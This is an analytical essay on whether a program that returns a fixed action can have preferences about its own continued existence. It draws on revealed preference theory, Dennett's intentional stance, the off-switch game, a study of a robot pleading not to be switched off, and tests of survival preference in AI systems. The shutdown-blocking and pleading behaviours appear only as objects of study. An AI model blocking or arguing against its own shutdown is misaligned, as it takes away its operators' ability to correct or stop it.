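# Whether a program that returns a fixed action has preferences or desires about its own future existence

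## The program and the question

A fixed-action program is a computer program that returns the same output whatever input it receives. A complete one fits on two lines:

```
input: what the operator is doing
return "block"
```

The program receives a report of what its operator is doing but does not use it. Suppose that the output "block" jams the switch the operator would use to turn the program off. Someone who watched only the behaviour would see the operator repeatedly try and fail to turn the machine off, and might well conclude that the machine wants to stay on, although the program's two lines contain nothing about staying on. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists hold different theories of what it is to prefer, desire or intend something, and whether this program wants anything at all, let alone its own future existence, depends on which theory is applied.

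*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that play a two-player game. Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program receives the other's source code as input. Two of the programs ignore this input and return a fixed action. CooperateBot's only instruction is to return C, for "cooperate", and DefectBot's is to return D, for "defect".

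### The basic terms

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. "Take an umbrella if it is raining and otherwise leave it at home" is a policy, and so is "take an umbrella every day". The second is a constant policy because the action is the same in every situation. A program that returns a fixed action also follows a constant policy. A system's policy describes what the system does but does not explain why.

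A preference is a ranking of one option or outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective, meaning that they belong to some person or group, and as comparative, so someone who prefers tea to coffee may not care much for either. A preference between goods can rest on a preference between results. For example, whether a woman prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a house or build one. Similarly, ranking the output "block" above the output "wait" is different from ranking a future in which one is running above a future in which one is off.

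A desire, or in everyday language a "want", is an attitude towards a state of affairs that counts in favour of bringing it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She will typically make herself a cup, and she feels the urge to if she cannot do so at once. The thought of tea pleases her and keeps coming back, and tea seems to her like a good idea. In a person these effects usually occur together. Theories of desire differ over which of them makes the state a desire and which only accompany it.

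An intention is a commitment to an action, or the aim with which someone acts. A person can intend to visit the zoo next Thursday without having done anything about it yet, and can buy flour with the intention of baking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) adds a third sense, intentional action, such as typing words on purpose rather than by leaning on the keyboard. The philosopher Michael Bratman stressed commitment, which makes an intention more than the strongest desire of the moment. Someone may want a cake all afternoon without deciding to bake one.

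A utility function represents preferences by assigning numbers to outcomes, histories or actions. If a person ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, the scores 2, 1 and 0 represent the ranking, and so do 20, 7 and 1. A history is a whole sequence of events, such as everything the person drank in a week. Economists once took utility to be an amount of pleasure, which they supposed people pursued. Most later treated preferences as basic and the numbers as a way of recording them. In that later sense, a person can have a utility function without having any numbers in mind, which makes it tempting to write one down for a program too.

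### The switch world

The switch world is a toy setting with one operator and one program. At each step, the operator reaches for the off switch with probability 1/2, and the program either blocks or waits. The operator switches the program off only if the program waits while the operator reaches. A program that has been switched off stays off.

Three programs serve as test cases. Always-wait returns "wait" at every step. It has an even chance of being switched off at each step, so its chance of still running after ten steps is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. On average, the operator switches it off at the second step. Always-block returns "block" at every step, and the operator never succeeds in switching it off. Always-plead only prints the sentence "Please do not switch me off". Printing doesn't affect the switch, and the operator reaches for the switch at random regardless of what is on the screen,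 so always-plead lasts no longer on average than always-wait.

Human operators are easier to influence. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot and were then told they could switch it off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot gave a scripted objection that included the words "Please do not switch me off!" and a statement that it was scared. Thirteen of the 43 left it on, compared with one of the 42 for whom the robot stayed silent. Those who did switch off an objecting robot hesitated about twice as long as those who switched off a silent one. One participant explained that the robot had said it did not want to be switched off. An experimenter in another room chose the robot's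 replies from a script throughout the session, so the robot as a whole was not a fixed-action program, but its plea was a fixed line. The study measured the effect of such a line on people, which would have been the same whether or not the robot wanted anything.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the published model closest to the switch world. In it, a robot with a task can carry it out at once, bypassing the human, announce it and wait while the human decides whether to switch the robot off, or switch itself off. If the human decides by tossing a coin and the task is worth 10, bypassing the human yields 10, waiting yields an average of 5 (10 half the time and 0 otherwise), and switching itself off yields 0. A robot that maximises expected value therefore bypasses the human. If the task is worth −10, the three values are −10, −5 and 0, and the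 same robot switches itself off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the robot's resistance to its objective, which it cannot achieve once it is off, and not to "a built-in instinct". They also show that waiting can become the best choice when the robot is uncertain what the human wants and the human uses the switch sensibly. Always-block behaves as the robot does when the task is worth 10, but it contains no task and no calculation.

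The names always-wait, always-block and always-plead were chosen to describe the programs' outputs. The online essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* imagines a robot programmed to find things that look blue and shoot them with a laser, and argues that people start to go wrong when they name the robot after a goal. Calling always-block a "survival program" would likewise assume that it has a goal of surviving, which is the question at issue.

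### Surviving, acting so as to survive, and wanting to survive

Three claims about always-block are easily confused: that it continues to exist, that its output helps it continue to exist, and that it wants to continue to exist. In the switch world, continuing to exist means continuing to run.

A thing can survive without wanting to, as a stone can for millions of years. Always-wait lasts ten steps in about one in a thousand runs, when the operator happens never to reach, and the actions it returns do not contribute to its survival.

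A program's effect on its own survival depends on its surroundings as much as on its code. Always-block keeps itself running because somebody connected the word "block" to a mechanism that jams the switch. If an engineer rewired the machine so that "block" cut the power, the same two lines of code would end the run at the first step. Likewise, pleading helps Always-plead survive when the operator is a sympathetic student, but it has no effect on an operator who acts at random.

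Wanting to survive is an attitude that requires neither survival nor effective action. A sailor adrift without a radio wants to live, although she can do nothing to improve her chances and may well drown. People also bring about things they do not want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who tends to stutter. On the simplest action-based definition, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about, which implies that she desires to stutter. Many philosophers who favour action-based theories respond by adding belief to the definition, so that a person desires something if she is disposed to do whatever she believes will bring it about. Always-block has the disposition that the simplest definition requires, since it reliably acts in a way that keeps it running. It is much harder to see whether it has anything that could count as a belief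 about what keeps it running.

So we can't tell whether always-block wants to run from a log showing it still running after a million steps, or from a proof that its output kept it running. Always-plead's output is the only one of the three that mentions being switched off, but it isn't good evidence of a want. It would be if a person said it, but a programmer chose this sentence and could just as easily have typed "Please switch me off".

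### A scale of simple systems

A program that returns a fixed action is only a little more complex than an object with no working parts, and much simpler than the neural networks now in wide use.

- A stone has no output in any useful sense. It stays where it is and lasts because it is hard.
- A fixed-action program adds an output that belongs to a set of possible outputs. The programmer who wrote "block" could have written "wait", so it makes sense to compare what the program returns with what it might have returned.
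- A thermostat adds sensing and feedback. It turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough, and what it does now changes the temperature that it will register later.
- A lookup table is a stored list that pairs every possible input with an output. It adds range: with enough rows it can give a different answer to every question, or to every sequence of questions, although all the answers are in the list before the first question arrives.
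- A trained network with frozen weights adds computation and a past. The weights are the numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs, and "frozen" means that training has stopped and they no longer change. The network works out its answers in stages, including answers to inputs that nobody listed, and its weights have the values they have because training favoured some outputs over others.

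The steps on this scale differ less than they seem to. A fixed-action program behaves exactly like a lookup table with the same entry in every row. If a frozen network runs without randomness, a large enough table could reproduce its answers over any finite set of inputs. The scale also ranks programs by their machinery, not by how much they want anything. Even that ranking is imperfect, since a program could compute for an hour at every step and still return "block" each time.

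### Why so small a case is useful

When Nora makes tea, she sees the kettle, remembers where she keeps the tea and chooses tea over coffee. People can say that she wants tea without deciding which of these abilities their claim depends on, because she has them all. Always-block has none of them. It senses nothing that affects its output, and it does not learn, so its output never changes. It also does not choose, at least in the sense of comparing "block" with "wait" before returning one of them.

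If always-block wants something, then wanting requires no sensing, learning or choice. Anyone who denies that it wants anything has to say what it lacks and apply the same standard to the other systems on the scale. If sensing is enough for wanting, a thermostat has wants. If a system must still be learning, a network stops having wants when its engineers freeze its weights, which is hard to accept if its behaviour stays the same. If wanting requires choice, someone has to explain what it means for a machine to choose when its output follows from its code.

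In the game Barasz and colleagues describe, the best reply to CooperateBot is to defect. They suspect that readers find this unkind because they picture CooperateBot as a trusting person, and they compare it instead to the common cold. The virus "could" mutate and put its host in hospital, but it does not, so with suitable payoffs it plays the part of CooperateBot against a patient who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. Hardly anyone would infect their friends to repay the virus. If a virus could predict what its host would do and mutate accordingly, they add, one might well negotiate with it. This is advice about how to play against a constant opponent, and it leaves open whether the opponent has preferences. It does show that almost anything can be cast as a player, given a broad enough idea of what it might have done instead.

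The main theories differ here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences in terms of choice. On a broad reading of that proposal, always-block prefers blocking because it blocks. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system has wants if treating it as a rational agent helps people predict it, and he extended this idea as far as thermostats. Other writers tie wanting to consequences, and ask whether the program would return something else if blocking no longer kept it running. Philosophers who take desires and intentions to be inner states look at what happens between the input and the output, where a deliberating program and a two-line one may differ even if both always return "block". Some hold that wanting comes in degrees, so even the simplest systems may have a very small amount of it.

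## The view that every behaviour reveals a preference

Economists' choice-based theory of preference is the easiest one for a program to satisfy. Under this theory, a program's preferences depend only on what it does when it could have done something else, regardless of what happens inside it. By that test, always-block prefers blocking to waiting, and always-wait has the opposite preference.

### Preference as a pattern of choice

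As Beck recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), economists in the 1930s explained what people buy by assuming that each buyer ranks the available goods. Nobody could observe such a ranking, and most economists thought that nobody could measure utility either. Paul Samuelson responded in 1938 with a proposal to work only from restrictions on choices, which anyone can observe. This proposal grew into revealed preference theory.

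Samuelson mainly required consistency, so a shopper who takes tea when she could have had coffee must not take coffee on another occasion when she could have had tea. From this he could derive much, but not all, of what the older theory implied about demand. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker derived the rest from a stronger condition that also excludes longer cycles, such as choosing tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea. A shopper who meets the stronger condition buys exactly as if she were maximising a utility function. Although the research programme began as an attempt to remove utility from economics, in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of her purchases.

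Economists now use these tools to predict choices they have not yet observed, by fitting a utility function to what people chose from other menus. Some economists go further and hold that a preference is nothing more than the pattern in the choices. This is a claim about a technical term, so an economist who holds it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her state of mind. She can also say that always-block prefers blocking without implying that the program feels anything.

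There is a good case for using the word this way. Most of economists' evidence about preferences comes from choices, so any other definition adds an inference that might be wrong. The theory also applies to any chooser, whatever process produces its choices, which is useful when psychologists disagree about the process. Always-block never returns "wait" when it could return "block", so it always meets Samuelson's condition and Houthakker's, which most shoppers sometimes violate.

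### The mentalist reply

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the opposite view, which they call mentalism. They hold that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena in the same way as electrons, which physicists cannot see but have good reason to believe in. On this view, a choice is evidence of a preference, and it is a mistake to treat the two as the same thing.

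One argument for mentalism is that economists use preferences to explain choices. If a diner's preference for the vegetarian dish is just the fact that she chooses it, then "she chose it because she prefers it" means only that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection assumes the wrong account of explanation. On a unificationist account, people explain an event by fitting it into a pattern that covers many others. The diner's preference fits her choice into a pattern that also covers what she cooks at home and what she orders next week. This reply helps less with always-block, because "it returns 'block'" covers the same million steps as "it prefers blocking" and is simpler.

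A second argument against the view is that choices also depend on beliefs. Beck describes Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam prefers wasabi will predict her next meal badly. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, partly agrees. She argues that the theory needs a limited mentalism, because the theorist must consider the agent's mental states to decide what options she is choosing between. Once the theorist has described the options properly, the theory can still define preference in terms of choice. On this account, Sam's choice reveals a preference for what she took to be avocado cream.

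It is hard to say what options always-block is choosing between. An operator might describe them as staying on and risking being switched off, and an engineer as jamming the switch and leaving it alone. Sam's beliefs settle which description fits her choice, but always-block has no evident beliefs. The only description that needs no belief is that the program chooses the word "block" over the word "wait". This is a preference between two outputs, and it doesn't concern the program's future. Always-block would make the same choice on a machine rewired so that "block" cut the power, and an observer who described the options by their results would have to conclude that it now prefers to be off.

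People also have preferences about things they never get to choose. A buyer who makes an offer on a house wants the seller to accept it, although only the seller can decide. Game theorists need such preferences to describe almost any game, but a strict choice-based theory has trouble accounting for them. The same problem arises in the switch world, where a program never gets a direct choice between running and being off. Whether always-wait keeps running depends partly on an operator who acts at random.

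Mentalism has its own difficulty, because people may lack the mental states it requires. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that a preference is a total comparative evaluation, a ranking that takes in everything the agent considers relevant. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma notes that most philosophers of decision theory are mentalists, then argues against mentalism. Her example, as Beck reports it, is a woman who drinks coffee one day for the taste and tea the next day to stay calm before an important meeting. To make these choices consistent, an economist has to say that she prefers coffee on a day with no meeting and tea on a day with one. Thoma doubts that people usually form such detailed attitudes before they choose.

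Beck responds by defending functionalism, a form of mentalism that identifies a mental state by its causes and effects. Because functionalism doesn't depend on what the state is made of, it can be as general as the choice-based theory and as neutral about psychology. Thoma's example makes it harder to deny that always-block has preferences merely because it never consciously ranks its options. But the woman in the example chooses as she does because she likes the taste of coffee and wants to stay calm, and always-block has nothing that corresponds to these desires.

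### A utility function for every policy

Someone who wants to attribute preferences to always-block can bypass this dispute by writing down a utility function and showing that the program maximises it. This can be done for any policy in four steps.

1. List what the policy does after every possible history.
2. Take each history together with each action that could come next. Score the pair 1 if the policy would take that action after that history, and 0 otherwise.
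3. Add up the scores over a run.
4. Compare policies. The original policy scores 1 at every step, and a policy that departs from it scores 0 wherever it departs.

For a policy π, a history h and an action a, U(h, a) = 1 when π(h) = a, and 0 otherwise. Over ten steps, always-block scores 10. A program that waited once, survived and blocked the other nine times would score 9.

Writers on AI safety illustrate the construction with a robot that only twitches. In one version, a random number generator drives its motors. The robot contains no goal and calculates no utilities, but the construction still yields a function that the robot maximises, by assigning a score of 1 to whatever movement the generator produces. If the robot breaks down and stops moving, the function can assign a score of 1 to that too.

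The third step needs care when a run can end early. Suppose always-wait earns one point for each "wait" in the switch world. The operator usually switches it off within a few steps, so it averages just under 2 points over ten steps. A rival program that waits when the operator's hand is away and blocks when the operator reaches averages 5. It earns no point when it blocks, but it always continues to the next step. Always-wait therefore does not maximise the number of times it waits. A program that did would protect its future opportunities to wait.

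There are two ways to repair the construction. One is to score the whole run at once, giving 1 if every action matches the policy and 0 otherwise. Always-wait then scores 1 however soon the operator switches it off. The other is to make later points worth less. If a point at each step is worth less than two thirds of a point at the step before, a long future of waiting no longer makes up for failing to wait now, and always-wait is again the best policy.

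A robot that just twitches has no reason to guard its power supply, though it would have one if it valued twitching and could plan. This difference matters in the dispute over whether consistent behaviour makes a machine dangerous.

The construction works for every policy because it derives the function from the policy. Nobody can use the function to predict a program's behaviour, because filling in the scores requires already knowing that behaviour. Defenders of the construction correctly point out that it puts very different systems into one format, which lets someone compare a person with a machine. But the comparison depends on the original description of each system, and the scores add nothing to it.

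John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few conditions acts as if she were maximising the average value of some utility function. These conditions rule out some behaviour when the outcomes are things like sums of money, which a person can rank inconsistently, but they rule out almost none when each outcome is a complete history that includes the agent's own actions, because then no two choices involve quite the same outcomes. Researchers who want to measure goals therefore restrict which utility functions count.

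A sensible-looking function that fits the program's behaviour is only one of many that do. Always-block maximises a function that rewards the word "block", one that rewards running, and one that rewards frustrating the operator. It also maximises the function that scores every outcome 0, since every policy maximises that function.

### Why behaviour does not separate preferences from rationality

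All of these readings assume that the program is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without that assumption when the agent is a person. Engineers would like machines to work out what a person wants by watching her, but people make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to find both her reward function and her planner. The reward function gives a score to each action in each situation. The planner is the procedure, including any biases, that turns the reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function together explain a policy if the planner produces that policy when given that reward function.

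Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can explain any policy. For every policy, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and returns that policy.

Always-wait shows how different the explanations can be. Suppose it has to act before anyone knows whether the operator will reach. Waiting gives it an even chance of being off at the end of the step, while blocking guarantees that it will be on.

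| Planner | Reward function | Average reward for "wait" | Average reward for "block" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for being off, 0 for being on | 1/2 | 0 | "wait" |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | 1 for being on, 0 for being off | 1/2 | 1 | "wait" |
| Returns "wait" whatever the rewards are | Any | Any | Any | "wait" |

The top row describes a rational agent that prefers being off. The middle row describes an anti-rational agent that prefers being on and reliably acts against that preference. The bottom row describes a planner that ignores its preferences, which could be anything. All three behave identically. Always-block has the same three explanations with "on" and "off" swapped.

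Watching for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy and can predict every action. Changing the surroundings helps only a little. On the rewired machine, where "block" cuts the power, both the rational agent that prefers being off and the anti-rational agent that prefers being on would switch to blocking. Always-wait keeps waiting, which rules them both out. No experiment of this kind could separate the two agents, because reversing both the preference and the planner leaves them acting the same way.

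Scientists often choose the simplest of several hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and they show that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds little more than two minus signs, so a person's real preferences and their exact opposites are about equally simple. Some of the simplest explanations are also absurd. In one, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, which is how the twitching robot's utility function works. In another, she has no preferences, and her planner happens to produce her behaviour.

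Her friends' explanation is longer because it has to include her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of one person would have to cover how strong this effect is in her and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue for this part of their case but do not prove it.

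Measuring an explanation's simplicity by its length has a limitation that matters more for small programs than for people. The length depends on the programming language, and switching languages can change it by more than the length of the entire always-wait program, which has only two lines. Counting symbols therefore can't decide between explanations of that program.

Reading the code is more informative than observing behaviour. The code shows that always-wait returns "wait" whatever reward function anyone attaches to it, so the planner that ignores its preferences is an accurate account of this program, though it would be an absurd account of a human being. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose result concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour. A second program that weighed being on against being off at every step, and always decided to wait, would behave identically.

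People do judge each other's preferences, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and how well they pursue it, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Samuelson's method rests on one of them, that people choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as a fair approximation in many cases, but add that a person who fails to achieve a goal she could have achieved did not necessarily want to fail. A chess player, for example, can lose her queen by mistake.

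An observer has some grounds for assuming that a person is roughly competent at getting what she prefers, since the observer can ask the player about her blunder and usually knows what it is like to make one. Nothing supports the same assumption about always-wait, but someone who says that the program must prefer being off, because it never blocks, has made that assumption.

Someone acting on a program's behalf can serve it badly if they guess its preferences wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, for any policy a helper follows, there is some reward function under which that policy's shortfall from the best policy is at least half the largest possible shortfall. An operator who wanted to do what always-wait would prefer could not tell from its behaviour whether to leave it on.

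### A program that goes round in circles

Although some utility function fits every policy, a particular kind of utility function may not. This program chooses from menus of two options:

```
input: a menu of two options
return "first"
```

A program that always outputs the word "first" has a fixed action, but what it gets depends on the menu. It gets A from the menu (A, B), B from (B, C) and C from (C, A). A utility function that matched these choices would need U(A) > U(B), U(B) > U(C) and U(C) > U(A). The first two inequalities imply U(A) > U(C), which contradicts the third, so no such function exists. The three choices satisfy Samuelson's consistency condition, because no pair of options comes up twice, but they violate Houthakker's, which rules out cycles. If the program is also offered the menu (B, A), it picks B and violates Samuelson's condition as well.

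Economists often say that a trader could exploit anyone with circular preferences. Suppose the program holds B, and the trader offers A in exchange for B and one cent. The program accepts because the exchange is listed first. The trader then offers C for A, and B for C, on the same terms, and the program ends up with B again and three cents less. But the program would also have accepted if each exchange had cost a million dollars, and it would have refused a free gift listed second. The trader is exploiting the order in which the options are listed. A person who really preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would care about the price.

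A function over positions fits the program easily. If the first position scores 1 and the second scores 0, the program chooses the higher score on every menu. One could also keep the letters but describe the options in more detail, so that "A, listed first, when the alternative was B" is a different option from "A, listed second, when the alternative was C". The circle then disappears, because no option appears on two menus. The same technique made the coffee drinker consistent. She has a reason to treat coffee before a meeting as a different option from coffee on a quiet day, since it affects her nerves. For the program, the only reason to distinguish the two versions of A is to make the theory fit.

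### What happens when the order is swapped

Many tests of preference involve picking one option from a list. Language models can favour an option because of its position in the list, so researchers often ask each question twice, with the order reversed the second time, and average the answers.

Suppose a tester asks a system whether it would rather keep running or be switched off, and always lists "keep running" first. A program that always answers "first" will choose to keep running every time, and will look as if it has a strong wish to survive. The same program will look as if it wants to die if the tester lists "be switched off" first. If the tester uses both orders equally often, the program will pick each option half the time and appear indifferent.

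The average alone cannot show why a system scored as it did. For each of five imaginary systems, the table gives the share of answers in favour of running.

| System | "Keep running" listed first | "Keep running" listed second | Average | Effect of position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "first" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |
| Tosses a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | none |
| Always answers "keep running" | 100% | 100% | 100% | none |
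| Leans towards running and towards the first option | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60 points |
| Leans towards running only | 60% | 60% | 60% | none |

The top two systems have the same average, as do the bottom two, although the systems in each pair behave quite differently. A tester can show this difference by reporting the effect of position as well as the average.

Two of these systems are fixed-action programs. When the tester swaps the order of the options, the program that always answers "first" appears indifferent, while the one that always answers "keep running" appears to have the strongest possible preference for survival, because its fixed output names an option rather than a position in the list. Swapping the order removes the effect of position, but it can't distinguish a preference from a fixed phrase. If the tester labels the options with letters, a program that always answers "A" seems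 to have a firm preference when "A" stays with "keep running" in both orders, and seems indifferent when "A" always labels the first option.

"Indifferent" is also a misleading word for the program that answers "first". A person who is indifferent between tea and coffee will usually take the tea if it comes with a ten-dollar note, whether the menu lists it first or second. The program takes the money only when the tea is listed first, so it still counts as indifferent on the averaged test. The result would be the same with ten million dollars, or with a choice between running for another hour and running for another thousand years.

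## The view that wanting is whatever helps predict behaviour

A utility function derived from a program's behaviour cannot help anyone predict that behaviour. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it helps people predict what it will do, and not otherwise. On his view, always-block wants to keep running only if people can predict its behaviour better by supposing that it does.

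### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance reasons from the system's materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the system will do what its designer intended. Most people predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without needing to know whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone who takes the intentional stance predicts what the system will do by treating it as a rational agent, in four steps.

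1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.

The rule for beliefs is to attribute to the system every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. For people, Dennett's list of basic desires begins with survival and also includes food, comfort and the absence of pain. Someone who attributes a bizarre or harmful desire to an agent has to give a special explanation of how the agent came to have it.

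Dennett claims that any system this strategy predicts reliably and in great detail "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He holds that there is an objective fact about what a system believes, but that people can discover it only by trying the strategy and seeing how well it works. His position draws on two other views. Some people think a belief is like a virus, an inner fact that a doctor could in principle find. Others think having a belief is more like having style, which depends on the observer's interests.

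Dennett finds that predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires works on people almost all the time, and on many simpler things. We can predict that a clam that believes there is danger will keep its shell shut until it believes the danger has passed, and that a thermostat will turn off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. The electrician used this idea to work out how to protect Dennett's water pump.

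### Stones, thermostats and fixed outputs

If lightning can want something, it is hard to see why a stone cannot. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) answers this with examples from a later essay by Dennett. A thrown stone follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't improve the prediction, because one would still have to explain why it takes that path and not another.

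A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" describes it about as simply as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". Dennett calls the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance.

On this view, a system can clearly have wants without deliberating. The Go-playing program AlphaGo contains a network that can choose strong moves from the current board without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights. Saying that it wants to win at Go is much shorter and gives an opponent a good idea of what to expect.

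On this view, always-block has no more desires than a stone does. The mechanical description, "it always returns 'block'", is very short and predicts every output. An observer taking the intentional stance would instead suppose that the program wants to survive and knows what the operator is doing, since it receives this as input. A rational agent with that desire and knowledge would block whenever the operator reached for the switch. When the operator's hand was away, blocking and waiting would serve it equally well, so the observer could only guess. The longer description therefore predicts about half of the steps.

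The strategy does worse with always-wait, which returns "wait" exactly when an agent that wanted to survive would block. The observer could suppose that always-wait wants to be off, but such a harmful desire needs a special story, and the only evidence for that story would be the behaviour it is meant to explain. Dennett regards what people freely say they want as the best evidence of what they want, but an observer can predict from always-plead's sentence only that the program will print it again.

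*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives another reason for drawing the border here. An animal looks for food in many ways, set off by different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly these behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food unifies them. Always-block does only one thing, which one line of code already explains, so it has no varied behaviours for a desire to unify.

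### McCarthy's thermostat and Searle's objection

The computer scientist John McCarthy took a similar view for practical reasons. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argues that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine, if one does so conservatively. An ascription is legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps people to understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. McCarthy thought such ascriptions were most straightforward for machines whose structure people know and most useful for machines whose structure they don't. His best-known example, the thermostat, is of the straightforward kind. He writes that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs".

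He also asked why anyone who had read a program's complete code would ascribe beliefs to it, since they could simulate it instead. He answered that the program's current state may be hidden, that the simulation may be a billion times too slow, and that "it has a false belief" may be the quickest way to describe a fault. None of these reasons applies to always-block, which has no hidden state and can be simulated in anyone's head.

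McCarthy's account also requires an ascription to carry information. It must distinguish the machine's present state from its past or future states, from the state it would be in under other conditions, or from the states of other machines. Saying that a thermostat believes the room is too cold passes this test, because the thermostat may be in a different state an hour later. Always-block is in the same state at every step. Saying that it wants to block does distinguish it from always-wait, but so does saying that it returns "block".

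The philosopher John Searle rejected McCarthy's conclusion in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He argued that the study of the mind starts from certain facts, including that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, and that a theory that gives beliefs to thermostats is therefore false.

McCarthy's paper contains a partial answer. He ascribes mental qualities one at a time, and he declines in advance to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". This lets him keep saying that the thermostat has beliefs, but it makes those beliefs very unlike a person's. Dennett's position is more open to objection, since he says that a system the strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense.

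Searle's objection matters less for always-block than for the thermostat, because the predictive view doesn't attribute beliefs to the program. Searle also starts from what everyone knows. Almost everyone agrees about thermostats, but people disagree about large neural networks, and appealing to common knowledge can't settle those disputes.

A harder problem for the predictive view is that the usefulness of ascribing desires depends on who is making the prediction. McCarthy concedes that ascribing mental qualities is perhaps never logically required, even for humans, and his reasons for doing it all concern limits on what people can find out and compute. A being that could simulate a person as easily as a programmer can simulate always-block would have as little use for ascribing desires to the person as the programmer has for ascribing them to the program. Defenders can reply by fixing a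 standard, such as usefulness to a predictor with a certain amount of knowledge and computing power. Researchers have since proposed mathematical standards of this kind.

### A test for agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues treat the question as a bet between two explanations. A device is a system that one describes directly by its mapping from inputs to outputs. An agent is a system that one describes by a goal, on the assumption that it usually acts well in pursuit of it. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely can apply Bayes' rule to what the system does:

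P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs, averaged over all the agents that the observer considers. M_device is the same average over devices.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device explanation, the triangle reacts to the cell in front of it and to its own last move. In the agent explanation, it wants to reach one of the four balloons and makes mistakes at some unknown rate. They chose the triangle's path and calculated how well each explanation predicted it. The scores below are negative log likelihoods, so a lower score means a better prediction, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

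| Path | As device | As agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

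The odds are hundreds of millions to one in favour of the circling triangle being a device, and about 940 to 1 in favour of the triangle heading straight for the magenta balloon being an agent. The slow trip to the blue balloon shows that an agent can also perform quite badly.

These results depend on which explanations the observer considers. The observer considered only the four balloons as goals, so the test did not check whether the wall-follower wanted to avoid walls. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When the observer allowed for changes of mind, the agent explanation scored 30.30 and the device explanation 64.49 (lower is better). Without that allowance, the agent score rose to 92.14 and the device explanation was better.

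### A program that always goes right

A fixed-action program can pass this test by accident. Suppose a program in the grid always returns "right". One balloon is straight ahead, at the far end of a long empty corridor, and the other three are directly behind. An observer watches the first ten steps.

An agent that wants the balloon ahead and makes mistakes at rate ε goes right ten times in a row with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰. Averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1, this is 1/11. Only one of the four equally likely goals fits, so the total is about 1/44. The other goals add almost nothing, because an agent pursuing one of them would have to make ten mistakes in a row.

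The device explanation begins with no idea how the device reacts to an empty cell. It treats every way of dividing the probability among the four directions as equally likely, which gives ten moves to the right a probability of 3! × 10!/13!, or 6/1716. (This simplifies slightly by treating all ten steps as the same situation, although the first step has no move before it.) So:

P(agent | ten moves right) = (1/44) / (1/44 + 6/1716) ≈ 0.87

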